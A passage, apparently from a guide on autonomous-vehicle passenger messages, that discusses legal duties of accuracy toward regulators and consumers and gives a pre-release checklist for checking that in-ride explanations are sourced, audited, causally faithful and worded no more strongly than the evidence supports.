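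A company's duty to be accurate is clearest when it deals with regulators. Cruise faced a criminal charge for a false report to NHTSA, not for anything it told a passenger. Omeiza and colleagues cite Article 12 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as a reason for vehicles to explain their decisions, but that article concerns clear communication about personal data. General consumer law in many countries prohibits misleading commercial claims, but it would apply more clearly to an advertisement promising that "the car always tells you why" than to a three-second message during a ride.

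### Before release

An operator should go through this checklist for each type of message, and repeat it after any major software update. If a message fails, the operator should weaken its wording or remove the message.

- Source known: engineers can identify the process that produces the message, the data it reads, and whether it runs before or after the driving decision.
- Record audit passed: the messages match both the perception record and the road within limits set in advance, with separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and signals.
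- Image tests passed: if a model writes the message from camera images, the text changes when the relevant object changes, and the model declines to answer when it can't see.
- Driving tests passed: removing the named object changes the planned path. If the operator presents the text as the model's reasoning, changing its meaning also changes the path.
- Wording no stronger than the evidence: the message names a class only above the chosen threshold, says "probably" only with calibrated probabilities, and says "for" only with evidence about the cause.
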